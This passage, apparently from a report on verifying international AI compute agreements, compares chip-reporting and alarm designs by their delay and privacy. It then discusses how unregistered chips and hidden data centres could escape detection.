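The slow version of the hourly scheme, with k = 2 and a 24-hour hold, can take 27 hours to deliver a warning. The parties could speed this up by shortening the slots, adding an alarm bit to every regular report, or letting a device send an alarm at once.

Cutting the reporting interval from an hour to a minute reduces the longest delay only to 24 hours and three minutes, because the 24-hour hold remains. Cutting the hold to a minute as well reduces the delay to four minutes. Outsiders still see the same constant stream before and after any alarm, true or false. The Verifier learns the time of each failure to the minute instead of the hour, so it learns more about an innocent job that happened to trip the check. A site with 100,000 chips would send 144 million verdicts a day, and the same error rate would produce 144 false failures a day. The devices and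 the Verifier would have to do 60 times as much checking.

Each report could carry yesterday's detailed figures, still delayed, and one current alarm bit, set to 1 if the alarm rule has been met and 0 otherwise. The bit waits only for the next hourly slot, so the longest delay for an alarm falls from 27 hours to four. As long as the reports have a fixed length and fresh encryption, an outside observer cannot tell a 1 from a 0 and so learns nothing from a false alarm.

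The Verifier learns roughly when something looked wrong. If the site sends a single bit for all its chips, set to 1 only when five fail together, the Verifier doesn't learn which chips failed or how many. A fixed rule has to set the bit, since a device that could set it freely could use it to send hidden messages. The Prover may see a 1 before the report leaves the site and withhold it, so a missing report should count as a 1 until the Prover explains it.

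The Verifier's response can still reveal an alarm. If inspectors fly out two hours after a report, anyone watching can infer what it contained. The Verifier can send follow-up questions at fixed times, and inspectors can make regular unannounced visits so that a visit prompted by an alarm looks like any other. But an inspection that has to happen within hours will be hard to disguise as routine.

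Wasil and colleagues use "chip-based reporting" to mean automatic notification when someone uses a chip for an unauthorised purpose. A notification sent outside the schedule arrives in seconds, but anyone watching the cable can infer its content, as with the failure reports in the Chip Security Act. After a false alarm, a rival's intelligence service might believe it had caught the site cheating, and the Verifier could not easily persuade it otherwise without revealing what the site had been doing.

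Dummy alarms, labelled as such inside the encryption like the test messages for the Prover's gateway, would help hide real ones. If the site sends an average of λ dummies a day at random times, an outsider who counts n alarms in a day should multiply the odds that one of them was real by n/λ. With an average of ten dummies, counting eleven alarms would raise the odds by only 10%. But the site must send at most one real alarm per event, because a burst from 60,000 chips would stand out among any reasonable number of dummies.

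| Design, with k = 2 | Longest delay before processing | What an outsider sees after an alarm, true or false | What the Verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly reports, 24-hour hold | 27 hours | Nothing new | The hour of the failure, a day late |
| One-minute reports, one-minute hold | 4 minutes | Nothing new | The minute of the failure |
| Alarm bit in hourly reports | 4 hours | Nothing new | The hour in which the rule was met |
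| Immediate alarm | 3 hours | A message at an odd time, unless dummies hide it | When the rule was met, to within seconds |

An immediate alarm arrives only an hour sooner than the alarm bit, because the device must wait for two failing hours before sending either. With ten-minute slots and a rule based on five chips in one interval, the alarm bit would arrive within half an hour of the start of a violation, and an immediate alarm would arrive at most ten minutes sooner. Those ten minutes would matter only against runs like the one that reaches 10<sup>24</sup> in 74 minutes, which would require an automatic block anyway. The alarm bit is therefore the best choice for routine use. Unscheduled alarms make most sense for events such as a broken enclosure, when the device may not survive until its next slot.

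### Chips that never report

Even very frequent reports cannot reveal a chip that nobody has registered. At the same effective speed of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, 1,000 hidden chips would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 29 days, and 10,000 would reach 10<sup>25</sup> in the same time. The registered sites would truthfully report passing their checks throughout.

Baker and colleagues argue that a system of checks is about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part, because a rational cheater will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection. If reports would expose 99.9% of violations on registered chips but other methods would find only half of all secret sites, the system would catch about half of violations, and faster reports would not raise that share.

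*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the rules. All the weapons programmes that inspectors missed came to light or ended before they produced a weapon, but not because of the inspections of declared sites.

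Koopmanschap and Barten treat finding capacity outside the control system as a separate problem from controlling the capacity inside it. They also warn that enforcement will be harder if dangerous abilities come to need less computing, because more actors could then break the agreement. If better algorithms made 10<sup>23</sup> operations as useful as 10<sup>24</sup> are now, the 1,000 hidden chips would need three days instead of 29.

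Evidence of hidden sites can come from satellite and infrared images, electricity use, customs and financial records, and whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues list a way around each, such as building underground or next to a power station. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because many small sites can work together on one training run. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a missing shipment could give the Verifier weeks or months of warning before anyone installs the chips and switches them on.
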